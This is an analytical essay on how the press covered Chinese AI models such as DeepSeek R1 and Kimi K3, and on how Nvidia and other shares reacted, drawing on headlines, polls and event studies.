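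People who rejected the Sputnik comparison often still accepted the claim behind it. The Washington think tank CSIS called R1 "Not a Sputnik Moment" in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, but still wrote that DeepSeek had built it "at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs". DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for R1.

### Equal scores, $6 million and a falling share price

The cost claim spread because reporters put it next to the scores. *DeepSeek* (Nusca, 2025), a Fortune newsletter of 28 January, included a report that DeepSeek had developed "its new large-language model" in two months for under $6 million. The next sentence cited a DeepSeek paper in which the model matched or beat o1 on several benchmarks. Each sentence is defensible alone, but the $6 million was for the final training of V3, and the scores were R1's. The report also put DeepSeek's cost at 3% to 5%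 of what o1 had reportedly cost, which implies $120 million to $200 million for o1. OpenAI had not published a figure.

One headline of 27 January combined the model's Chinese origin, its lower price and the fall in US tech stocks: *Chinese app DeepSeek hammers US tech stocks with cheaper open-source AI model* (2025). AllSides collected the article from an outlet it rates as leaning right. The article's text was more careful, and described DeepSeek as appearing to be "nearly matching" the capability of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

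Reporters then cited the fall in share prices as evidence for the story they thought had caused it. The Fortune newsletter attributed the losses to investors having "come to terms with the broader implications of DeepSeek", as though investors had examined the claim and found it true. On 31 January the Italian edition of the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, said that DeepSeek's record results had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry, citing the drop in American shares. A fall in Nvidia's share price can show that investors expect lower profits, or expect other investors to sell, but it can't show how good R1 is, because many of the sellers had learned about R1 from the same kind of coverage.

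Some accounts even gave the day of the price fall as the release date. *DeepSeek, another Sputnik* (Fernández-Galiano, 2025), an opinion piece in an architecture magazine, dated the launch of R1 to 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell, but DeepSeek had released it a week earlier.

The press also reported sceptical views quickly. The same Fortune newsletter quoted the stock analyst Dan Ives, who doubted that any major American company would build on DeepSeek, and carried an article arguing that cheaper models might increase demand for chips. But these points came after the headline and the losses, so fewer readers would have reached them.

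### What studies of the coverage found

A content analysis applies one procedure to a defined set of articles, which makes it harder to pick only the examples that suit an argument. Lupano (2025), in *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, used this method on two online editions of the People's Daily. She searched both for "DeepSeek" over two months in early 2025 and found 27 commentaries in Chinese (about 65,000 characters) and 15 articles in Italian (about 5,200 words). Software identified terms that appeared unusually often compared with a large collection of ordinary web text. Lupano grouped these terms into themes and then read the articles closely.

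The Chinese commentaries presented DeepSeek as one of several companies whose success belonged to the nation under the Party's leadership. They barely mentioned its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and tended to play down the company's achievements. The Italian articles were more triumphant, with talk of "alarm bells" for American industry, and presented Nvidia's decision to offer DeepSeek's models on its own platform as an admission of their strength. Lupano concluded that Chinese official media took a more assertive tone with foreign readers than with domestic ones.

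The difference in tone may simply reflect how the sample was built. The Italian edition had published so few opinion pieces that Lupano added news reports to that half of the sample, and a news report about a bad day on the stock market will contain phrases like "sharp decline" whoever writes it. She also contrasted both editions with European and North American coverage, which in her view paid more attention to the founder and the technology, but she did not sample that coverage. Her method identifies themes, so it does not show how many articles claimed that China had caught up.

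Older research on Chinese media had similar findings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 analysis by van Noort that found national pride and optimism throughout state-aligned coverage of AI and almost nothing about risks.

Studies like these describe what journalists published, but cannot show what readers came to believe. A larger study, *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China* (2020), tried to connect the two. It used a language model to score the tone of media coverage of China on eight topics, then compared the scores with 101 surveys of American opinion. Despite its title, the paper describes its analysis as "not causal". Coverage and opinion can move together because both respond to the same events, or because people seek out news they already agree with.

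### Four stories from 2026

By 2026 reporters had far more measurements to draw on than in January 2025, but three of the four stories compared here had headlines that their articles did not fully support. The only story whose article fully supported its headline was in a Chinese state newspaper.

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* in July, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. The article relied on two Arena rankings. In front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the general text ranking, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, but Axios did not claim that it beat Fable 5 there. Axios wrote that Kimi K3 had caught up with models that had "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago", which means China was still some weeks behind, although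 the headline implies no lag.

Axios also compared Kimi K3's Arena rankings with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's newest model was eight months behind, and suggested that the American lead "may have collapsed". Some of that apparent collapse probably comes from switching measures, since Arena counts visitors' votes and CAISI scores models on tasks with right answers. Axios called the Arena results "tests" and did not mention the voting. It noted only well into the article that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation, that Chinese companies had obtained smuggled chips, and that stronger American models were on the way.

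Other reporters described the same week in softer language. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Chow also disclosed that Alibaba, which had just announced one of the models, owns the newspaper.

The Associated Press reported in a September headline that China "closes the technology gap with the US" as the world debates the risks of AI. The article described China as "rapidly catching up" and cited Stanford's annual report as finding that China "appears to be erasing" the American lead. Stanford's own summary, which Wilkins quoted at Futurism, was that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". The agency softened that finding in the article but strengthened it in the headline. BNN Bloomberg, a Canadian business channel, then ran the story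 with the page title "China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.", which left out the debate about risks.

The September article used a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmarks into a single index. Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. To its credit, the agency reported this drop, though the July ranking alone would have made a more dramatic story. But a ranking is a crude measure of distance, because six new models push an older one down six places whether they beat it narrowly or by a lot.

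On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to "around 3 percent", the lowest on record, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. It attributed the figures to analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence but didn't name the benchmark. The benchmark was LiveBench, which the Chinese news portal ifeng had named four days earlier in *DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash cuts the benchmark gap between top Chinese and US models to 3%* (凤凰网, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

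A percentage gap makes more sense here than for Arena ratings, since LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100 and have a real zero. But the gap shrinks as both models approach full marks. The DeepSeek model lost about 14% more marks than the leader, 18.9 against 16.6.

Unlike ifeng's article, China Daily's left out that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and that the Bloomberg analyst, Robert Lea, had warned that such rankings keep changing. China Daily also cited Stanford's 2.7% a few paragraphs after the 3% without telling readers that the two figures come from unrelated scales. Near the end, it did quote Chinese experts on the weaknesses of Chinese AI. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, named difficult reasoning, tool use and original innovation, and Tang Jie of Tsinghua University added high-end chips.

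Another Chinese site, Guancha, left the benchmark out of its headline, *Latest report: US AI lead over China falls to 3%, a record low* (观察者网, 2026). The headline presented a difference between two LiveBench scores as the size of the US lead.

Headlines can exaggerate in the other direction too. When CAISI reported the eight-month lag, the German technology site The Decoder ran the story as *China is falling behind in the AI race, according to a US government benchmark*. "Falling behind" means that the lag is growing, not just that it exists. CAISI did describe a widening gap, but the article included contrary evidence that the headline left out. It said that Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests. It also warned that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

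Reporters could have read in DeepSeek's own paper on V4 that the model was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly level with current American models. The paper offered some support for both accounts, since it also contained flattering scores.

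### The case for the coverage

Editors could fairly reply that the exact gap was not the main news. A model that is nearly as good, costs much less and can run on a customer's own computers matters to buyers even if it is six months behind. Axios made this argument, noting that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and "does not have to be the world's single best model to upend the market". The economist Daron Acemoglu, who was not keen on the Sputnik label, thought in February 2025 that a Chinese start-up "beating Big Tech at its own game" raised difficult questions for the United States, and he hoped that American companies would learn from it (Acemoglu, 2025).

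Usage figures support this defence. According to China Daily, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, over 30 days to early October 2026. It handled about 85 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But OpenRouter's customers shop around, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, is a more telling example. The Decoder reports that it built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one and could then charge much less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

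The defence justifies some of the coverage, such as "cheaper open-source AI model", and it would have justified a headline about Kimi K3's price. It is a much weaker defence of "erased America's AI lead", which is a claim about the gap. It also doesn't justify the use of the $6 million figure in January 2025, because the amount a developer spends on one training run is different from the price its customers pay.

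### Who do people think is ahead?

Two polls from June 2026 gave opposite results on which country Americans think leads in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% chose the United States, 18% thought the two were equal and 33% were not sure. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First, 51% of Americans said the United States was leading, 24% chose China and 25% answered "don't know", according to Futurism.

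Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since the Public First answers add up to 100% without anyone choosing "equal". If Pew's undecided respondents had been forced to pick, many might have picked their own country. That could explain why the American figure is higher in the Public First poll, but not why the Chinese figure is 12 points lower. The rest presumably comes from the wording, the samples or the questions asked beforehand. People who have just answered questions about trust or jobs may not take "more advanced" and "leading" to mean the same thing.

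China's reputation is stronger outside the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported that a clear majority put China ahead on "AI capability and innovation" in 11 of the 15 countries, all except the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. But respondents trusted China less even where they thought it more capable, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026).

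An earlier survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that only 15% of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years, as Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that September.

None of this shows that headlines changed anyone's mind. Both June polls were conducted before Kimi K3's release, so they cannot reflect the July coverage. In Pew's survey, 36% of people who use AI chatbots said China was ahead, as did 36% of people who don't, although users were more likely to name the United States and less likely to be unsure.

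Polls tend to take the idea of a race for granted, as Pew's title does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that Americans have come to believe the two countries are already racing to build AI far beyond human ability, although China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it is racing. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) tested this framing on 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when warned that it might give China the lead.

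That is evidence that the race argument does not win over most voters, but it doesn't show how many it persuades. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample the same question without mentioning China. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on news, though it would be cheap to run. Researchers could show some readers "China just erased America's AI lead" and others a headline reporting that a Chinese model was a few weeks behind and 40% cheaper, then ask both groups which country is ahead.

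## Why did Nvidia lose almost $600 billion in one day?

Polls give only a rough idea of who believes that China has caught up, but investors who change their minds tend to trade, which moves share prices. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models. Its shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January 2025 and at about $118.50 on Monday 27 January, a fall of 17%. Its market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, fell by about $590 billion. The previous record for a one-day loss was $279 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, and Nvidia also set that record, in September 2024.

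The loss was a record in dollars mainly because Nvidia had become so large. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reports that Nvidia's shares rose 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024. Those gains left the company worth about $3.5 trillion. The same 17% fall at a company worth $200 billion would have cost shareholders $34 billion.

Published totals range from $589 billion to $594 billion because data providers recorded slightly different closing prices, probably by counting different trades as the last of the day. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, listed 24.49 billion shares in mid-November, so each one-cent difference in the closing price changes the loss by about $245 million. NBC DFW's closing price of $118.58 gives a loss of $589 billion, the same as Bloomberg's figure. *Stock Market Update* (2025), a closing summary from the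 news service Briefing.com, listed $118.42, which gives $593 billion. Athrappully (2025), in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*, reported a price of $118.51 and a loss of $593.7 billion, but that price gives $590 billion.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 3.1%, and the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies, fell 1.5%. But six of the eleven sectors in the S&P 500 rose, and so did the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies.

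### Two reasons to sell

Investors might have sold Nvidia because they thought China had caught up, or because they thought good AI models needed fewer chips. They could believe either without the other. If DeepSeek had matched OpenAI by spending as much as OpenAI did, American AI companies would have had a new rival, but Nvidia would have had little reason to expect fewer orders, and a closer race might have brought it more. If an American start-up had released R1 at the same cost, forecasts of chip sales would have looked just as doubtful.

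The first belief should mostly hurt companies that sell AI models. The second should hurt companies that supply chips, data centres and electricity, and help companies that buy them. The table shows what happened on 27 January. Its figures come from *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025), NBC DFW, Athrappully, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Taboga is an economist at Italy's central bank.

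| Business | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia | −17% |
| AI chips | Broadcom | −17% |
| AI chips | AMD | −6% |
| Data centres | Oracle | −14% |
| Electricity | Vistra | −28% |
| Electricity | Constellation Energy | −21% |
| Power equipment | GE Vernova | −21.5% |
| AI models and cloud services | Alphabet | −4.2% |
| AI models and cloud services | Microsoft | −2.1% |
| AI models and cloud services | Amazon | +0.2% |
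| AI models and social media | Meta | +1.9% |
| Phones and computers | Apple | +3.2% |
| Chinese technology | Alibaba | +2.9% |
| Chinese technology | Tencent | +1.4% |

This pattern fits the belief about chips much better. An electricity company in Texas does not compete with DeepSeek, but it loses customers if nobody needs the data centres. Meta builds its own models, so a strong free rival might have hurt it, yet its shares rose. Three days earlier it had announced plans to spend as much as $65 billion that year, and cheaper AI would lower that bill. Taboga also reads the losses as a response to news about the cost of making AI, and contrasts them with the market fall of July 2026, which hit rival Chinese AI companies hardest.

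The falls in Alphabet's and Microsoft's share prices are some evidence for the first belief. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most exposed to a new rival, had no listed shares, so the table can't show what investors thought of them.

The belief about cost also depended on the belief about parity, because a cheap model is evidence about the chips needed for good AI only if the model is good. R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI was already selling, so investors who thought it equalled the best American models would have overestimated how much computing power the leading companies could do without.

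Some of the selling may not have depended on either belief. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, noted that the companies whose valuations had soared on enthusiasm for AI were the most exposed. Vistra had been the second-best performer in the S&P 500 in 2024. Palantir had been the best, and it was down 7% by mid-afternoon even though it is a software company whose products should benefit from cheaper models. Investors who simply wanted to take profits on the previous year's winners would have sold both.

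### How an event study works

Researchers try to separate the effect of a piece of news from everything else that moves a share by running an event study. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, work out what it should have done on the day of the news, and subtract that from what it did. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

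Here β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily drift. Researchers estimate both from ordinary trading before the event. One study of DeepSeek used 120 trading days ending 20 days before the release, so that early rumours would not affect the estimates.

If Nvidia's β is 2 and its α is close to zero (values assumed for simplicity), the S&P 500's 1.5% fall on 27 January implies an expected fall of 2 × 1.5%, or 3%, for Nvidia. Nvidia actually fell 17%, so about 14 percentage points of the fall were abnormal. For a company worth $3.5 trillion, that is roughly $490 billion of the $590 billion loss. If Nvidia's unexplained daily moves were typically about 2.5%, also an assumption, a 14% move would be more than five times the usual size and very unlikely to be chance.

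Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the S&P 500, so its own fall pulled the index down and inflated the expected fall. According to Voronoi, a website for data charts, the rest of the index fell by only about 0.4%. With the same β, Nvidia's expected fall shrinks to 0.8% and the abnormal part grows to about 16%. A version of the S&P 500 that gives every company equal weight rose 0.1% that day, so by that measure the whole fall was abnormal. A more careful estimate would use a new β for each index, but the market as a whole probably explains less than a fifth of the loss.

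News often reaches investors over several days, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a window of days, which gives the cumulative abnormal return. A longer window captures late reactions but also includes more unrelated news. In the week of 27 January, for example, companies making up about 40% of the S&P 500's value were due to report earnings. An abnormal return shows that a share's price moved unusually, but researchers have to argue separately for what caused the move.

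### What event studies of DeepSeek found

The most informative study looks at companies that use AI. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary draft from a doctoral project in Singapore, compares US companies that mentioned generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls with companies that did not. It measures returns from 21 January, the first trading day after R1's release, to 28 January, adjusting for the market and for the usual differences between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. The companies that mentioned AI gained about 1.2% relative to the others, worth roughly $200 billion across 733 companies. AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6%.

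Users gained and suppliers lost, as would happen if investors expected AI to become cheaper. Zhao ran the same comparison on the days just before the release and found no significant difference, so the gap was probably not an existing trend. The gain also did not reverse over the following month. Still, $200 billion is about a third of what Nvidia alone lost.

Unlike Nvidia, Chinese computing-power companies, such as makers of chips and servers, outperformed their home market on average after the DeepSeek-R1 release. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, studied 152 AI-related companies on mainland Chinese exchanges, measured against an index of 300 large companies. Over the ten trading days after the release, the cumulative abnormal return averaged 5.9%. It was 15.1% for the 38 computing-power companies and 4.9% for the 99 that apply AI in fields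 like education and healthcare. After twenty days, it was 28.7% for the computing-power companies and −1.4% for those applying AI.

If investors everywhere had concluded only that AI needs fewer chips, shares in the Chinese suppliers should have fallen, as Nvidia's did. Chinese investors may have expected DeepSeek's success to bring orders to domestic suppliers. If so, the belief that China had caught up raised share prices in China.

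Li's estimates are fragile. When Li used an index of 1,000 smaller companies as the market benchmark, the ten-day figure fell from 5.9% to 1.1% and the twenty-day figure fell from 3.6% to −4.2%. Li concluded that the change of index did not affect the main result, which is hard to accept when the twenty-day figure changed sign. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results. The 11-day window has 1,672 observations (152 companies times 11 days), so Li appears to have treated each company on each day as independent evidence. Shares in one industry move together, so 152 companies responding to the same news are closer to one independent observation than to 1,672.

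Two smaller studies of American shares also found losses. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) reported a significant negative reaction among US chip companies, with a stronger effect on specialised AI companies than on larger ones. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, examined 11 of the largest technology companies for ten days on either side of 20 January and found negative abnormal returns before, during and after the release. Investors could conceivably have reacted early, since DeepSeek's V3 was already public, but other news or a poorly fitting benchmark seems a likelier explanation for the losses before the release.

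A new AI model does not usually hurt AI shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the three days around a release, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by an average of 1.1 percentage points. The paper lists DeepSeek's R1 twice, for its release on 20 January and its "market recognition" on 27 January.

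### Why did investors wait a week?

By the time Nvidia's shares fell, V3's low training cost had been public for a month and R1's scores for a week. If share prices reflected public information quickly, most of the loss should have come earlier.

Some of the delay has simple causes. American exchanges were closed on 20 January, so investors had only four trading days between R1's release and the weekend. Most of them don't read technical papers. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a social network, reports that machine-learning specialists noticed R1 immediately but that wider public attention did not peak until 27 January. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US chart on Sunday 26 January, and American Google searches for the company peaked on 28 January, according to Zhao.

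Taboga attributes the late reaction to the first data on adoption and to analyses by outsiders. An investor could reasonably ignore a little-known company's own test scores until other people had tried the model. The app's popularity is a strange reason to sell chipmakers' shares, however, because answering users' questions takes computing power. Its popularity showed that people liked R1, which supported the claim about quality, but it wasn't evidence of how few chips DeepSeek had used.

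Other news that week suggested that demand for Nvidia's chips would grow. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a $100 billion joint venture to build data centres, and Meta's shares hit a record after it announced its higher spending on the Friday. Anyone who had concluded by Wednesday that R1 was bad for Nvidia would have been betting against the spending plans of some very large customers. Holders with private doubts may also have seen no reason to sell until others seemed about to, and after a weekend of alarming headlines they would all have expected selling at the same time. That would account for the speed of Monday's fall, though no published study tests the explanation.

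The delay makes it hard to choose dates for an event study. A three-day window around 20 January misses the fall, and a researcher who picks 27 January has chosen the date because prices fell on it. Zhao's longer window largely avoids these problems, and the results held when Zhao moved it.

### The recovery and the demand for chips

Within a day, many analysts thought the fall was "overdone", a view reported in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025). Analysts at the financial firm Cantor told clients that progress in AI would lead to the industry "wanting more compute, not less". Brian Colello of Morningstar, an investment research company, doubted that cloud companies would pause their plans and kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. That was below Friday's price and above Monday's, so by his estimate the shares had gone from somewhat overvalued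 to somewhat undervalued.

The shares later more than made up the loss. StatMuse, a data website, has since listed Nvidia at $220.85, about 55% above its price on the Friday before the fall. Nvidia's sales also kept growing. By Taboga's figures, the company took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the three months to April 2026.

Cantor's argument goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Cheaper power made it worth using engines for more things. The same can happen with AI if usage grows by more than the computing power per task shrinks:

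change in total computing power = change in computing power per task × change in number of tasks

Suppose a better method cuts the computing power needed for each task to a tenth. Total demand for computing power then doubles if people use AI for 20 times as many tasks, but halves if they use it for only five times as many. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. If prices fall in line with computing power, total demand rises only when the elasticity is above 1. Efficiency therefore doesn't guarantee more chip sales, and investors who sold in January 2025 were in effect betting on an elasticity below 1.

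Taboga estimates that weekly usage on OpenRouter has since grown about 110-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Usage of closed models from the four leading American developers grew nearly 40-fold in the same period, even as their share of the traffic fell from 64% to 23%. Taboga calls the combination of cheaper tokens and higher chip sales "Jevons paradox in practice".

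The figures show that the simplest version of the January fear, that cheaper models would soon shrink the market for AI chips, was wrong. They are weaker evidence that cheaper models caused the growth. Models became much more capable over those eighteen months, and people might have bought more AI even at the old prices. Some of the extra tokens come from newer models using more per task, because they write long chains of reasoning before they answer and work through tasks in many steps. OpenRouter is a single marketplace, and part of its growth may come from customers who used to buy elsewhere.

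Buyers don't always choose the cheapest model, either. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Cheaper models had taken most of the traffic by July 2026, so price did eventually matter, but it is hard to credit DeepSeek's efficiency for the growth of the expensive models.

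Colello gave a different reason for expecting Nvidia's sales to hold up. He said demand for its chips still exceeded supply. When customers are waiting for chips, a method that lets each of them do more with fewer will shorten the queue before it reduces sales. Nvidia's revenue could then keep rising for a while even if the elasticity were below 1. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much computing power customers wanted but could not buy, which chipmakers don't publish.

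## Did later Chinese models cause the same alarm?

Nvidia's recovery gave investors a reason to worry less about the next strong Chinese model, and they mostly did worry less for almost eighteen months. Chinese companies kept releasing models that they compared with the best American ones, but none of those releases caused a fall like the one on 27 January 2025. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares fell from Taipei to New York, and within a week the White House had accused the company of stealing American technology.

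The table lists the best-known releases after R1. For the 2025 models, the price changes are rounded and run from the last close before the release to the close three trading days later.

| Release | Claim | Nvidia and the Nasdaq | US official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Max, January 2025 | Beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on most tests | Nvidia −7%, Nasdaq −0.5% | None of note |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Matched leading closed models on some coding tests | Nvidia +4%, Nasdaq flat | None of note |
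| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | Better than DeepSeek's own earlier models | Nvidia +2.5%, Nasdaq +1% | CAISI tested it and placed it behind American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Beat GPT-5 on some reasoning and web-search tests | Nvidia +2%, Nasdaq flat | None of note |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Scores near current American models, though three to six months behind by its own paper | No fall that reporters recalled in July | CAISI put it eight months behind |
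| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Close to Anthropic's Fable 5 | Nvidia −2.2%, Nasdaq −1.4% on the first full day | Accusation of theft, threat of sanctions |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, autumn 2026 | Within 3% of the best American score on LiveBench | Nasdaq −4.5% in the week after the headlines, on other worries | None of note |
| GLM-5.4, November 2026 | Matches models up to four times its size | Nvidia +31% that day, on news about its chief executive | None of note |

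### The quiet releases

Only one 2025 release in the table, Qwen 2.5 Max, was followed by a clear fall in Nvidia's shares, and it is a poor test of how investors reacted to later Chinese models. Alibaba released it two days after the January crash, when investors were still working out what R1 meant. Nvidia's revenue also faced a direct threat because Washington was considering tighter limits on the chips the company could sell to China.

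Nvidia's shares were higher three trading days after each of the other 2025 releases, but other news could easily have hidden a small effect. Four days after Kimi K2's release, the shares rose 4% because Nvidia expected to resume selling one of its chips to China. They fell almost 4% on the day Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which could have been attributed to the model, but many other technology shares also fell that day, and Nvidia's regained the loss by the following Monday.

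Indirect evidence suggests that DeepSeek V4 Pro did not bring back the fear of January 2025, although it should have been the release most likely to do so because it came from the same company. CNN's *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* cited January 2025 as the precedent for the Kimi K3 selloff, and a strategist quoted in Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Slide Into Bear Market in AI Unwind* spoke of "DeepSeek-like concerns". A market fall in April 2026 would have given them a more recent example.

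Share prices reveal little about two Chinese models released since Kimi K3, because other news was affecting the market. The Nasdaq fell 4.5% in the week after the October headlines about DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but the Associated Press, in *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about how long the rush to build AI data centres would last. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, the same day Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as chief executive two weeks earlier in a scandal over a customer suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31%, according to Global Times, in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, which would have hidden any effect of GLM-5.4.

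### Kimi K3 and the shares

Moonshot released Kimi K3 early on Friday 17 July in Beijing, which was Thursday afternoon in New York. It immediately became the first open-weight model to top Arena's front-end coding ranking, with 1,679 points, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Some people in the Chinese industry called it a "DeepSeek 2.0 moment".

Asian exchanges were the first to trade for a full day after the release. Taiwan's main index closed down more than 6% and Japanese shares fell 4%, while South Korea's exchange was closed for a holiday. Shortly after New York opened, the Nasdaq was down 2%, and Nvidia later fell by more than 3%. People often repeat these figures, but the American ones were recorded before the market closed.

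Investors bought back some of the shares before the close. The Nasdaq finished down 1.4% and Nvidia down 2.21%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Nvidia's market value had briefly dropped to $4.86 trillion, below Apple's, as Towfighi and Isidore (2026) reported in *Nasdaq drops 1% after China’s latest AI breakthrough rattles tech stocks*. For a company worth about $5 trillion, a 2.21% fall is a loss of roughly $110 billion, less than a fifth of its loss in January 2025.

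The week looked worse for chipmakers as a group. The Philadelphia semiconductor index of US-listed chip companies had its steepest weekly loss in over a year and closed on Friday 20.2% below its June record, according to CNA's *Wall St ends lower for the day and week*. Traders call a 20% fall a bear market, so on the first full trading day after Kimi K3's release there were also headlines about a bear market in chips.

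Most of that 20.2% fall came before Friday. Bloomberg put the index's loss on Friday at 1.6%, so by Thursday evening it was already about 19% below its record. The Chinese financial site 金融界 measured from a different June peak and had declared the bear market a day earlier, in *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026).

The fall was also short. The Straits Times reported in *Wall St ends higher on chip stocks recovery; earnings in focus* that the chip index rose on Monday and gained another 5.2% on Tuesday 21 July. A small third gain on Wednesday, reported in The Standard's *Wall Street indexes dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus*, brought it roughly back to its level before Thursday's losses. The Nasdaq had regained 88% of Friday's loss by Tuesday, then slipped on Wednesday. By 9 October it was about 7% above its 17 July level.

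### How much of the fall was Kimi K3's?

Chip shares had been falling for weeks before Kimi K3 came out. On 7 July the chip index lost 4.65% after record results from Samsung failed to satisfy investors (The Straits Times, *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers*, 2026). Reuters had also reported that DeepSeek was designing its own AI chip, so news from China played some part even then. On 16 July the index lost another 4.3%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had raised its planned spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. 金融界 reported that this made investors doubt whether such spending could last, though a year earlier they might have taken it as a sign of strong demand.

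Alphabet's shares also fell almost 4.5% that Thursday on reports that Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026). They lost another 3.2% on Friday. Kimi K3 may have caused some of Friday's loss, since a strong new rival hurts a company more when its own model is late, but there is no way to tell how much.

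The broad fall in shares on Friday looks more like a response to oil and inflation than to a new chatbot. The United States and Iran had exchanged attacks overnight, oil futures rose above $85 a barrel, and investors worried that inflation would return. Ten of the eleven S&P 500 sectors fell, and only energy rose. By contrast, eight sectors rose on Thursday 16 July, when the worries were mainly about AI, and most sectors rose in January 2025 while Nvidia fell sharply. Weak forecasts from Netflix, whose shares fell 7.3%, also pulled down the sector that contains Alphabet and Meta.

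The abnormal return is a rough estimate of how much of Nvidia's fall Kimi K3 could explain. The S&P 500 fell 1.01% that day. If Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market, as assumed in the January example, it would have been expected to fall about 2%. It fell 2.21%, an abnormal return of about −0.2%, compared with about −14% in January 2025. As in January, this method may understate the effect, since the news itself may have pulled the market down. But even if Kimi K3 caused all of Nvidia's loss, the reaction was about an eighth as large as January's.

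The larger falls in Taiwan and Japan are harder to interpret because investors there were responding to both Kimi K3 and Thursday's chip losses in New York in the same session. Taiwan's market also depends heavily on TSMC, whose spending plans had just alarmed investors. Asia may have reacted strongly to Kimi K3, but a 6% fall cannot be attributed to it alone.

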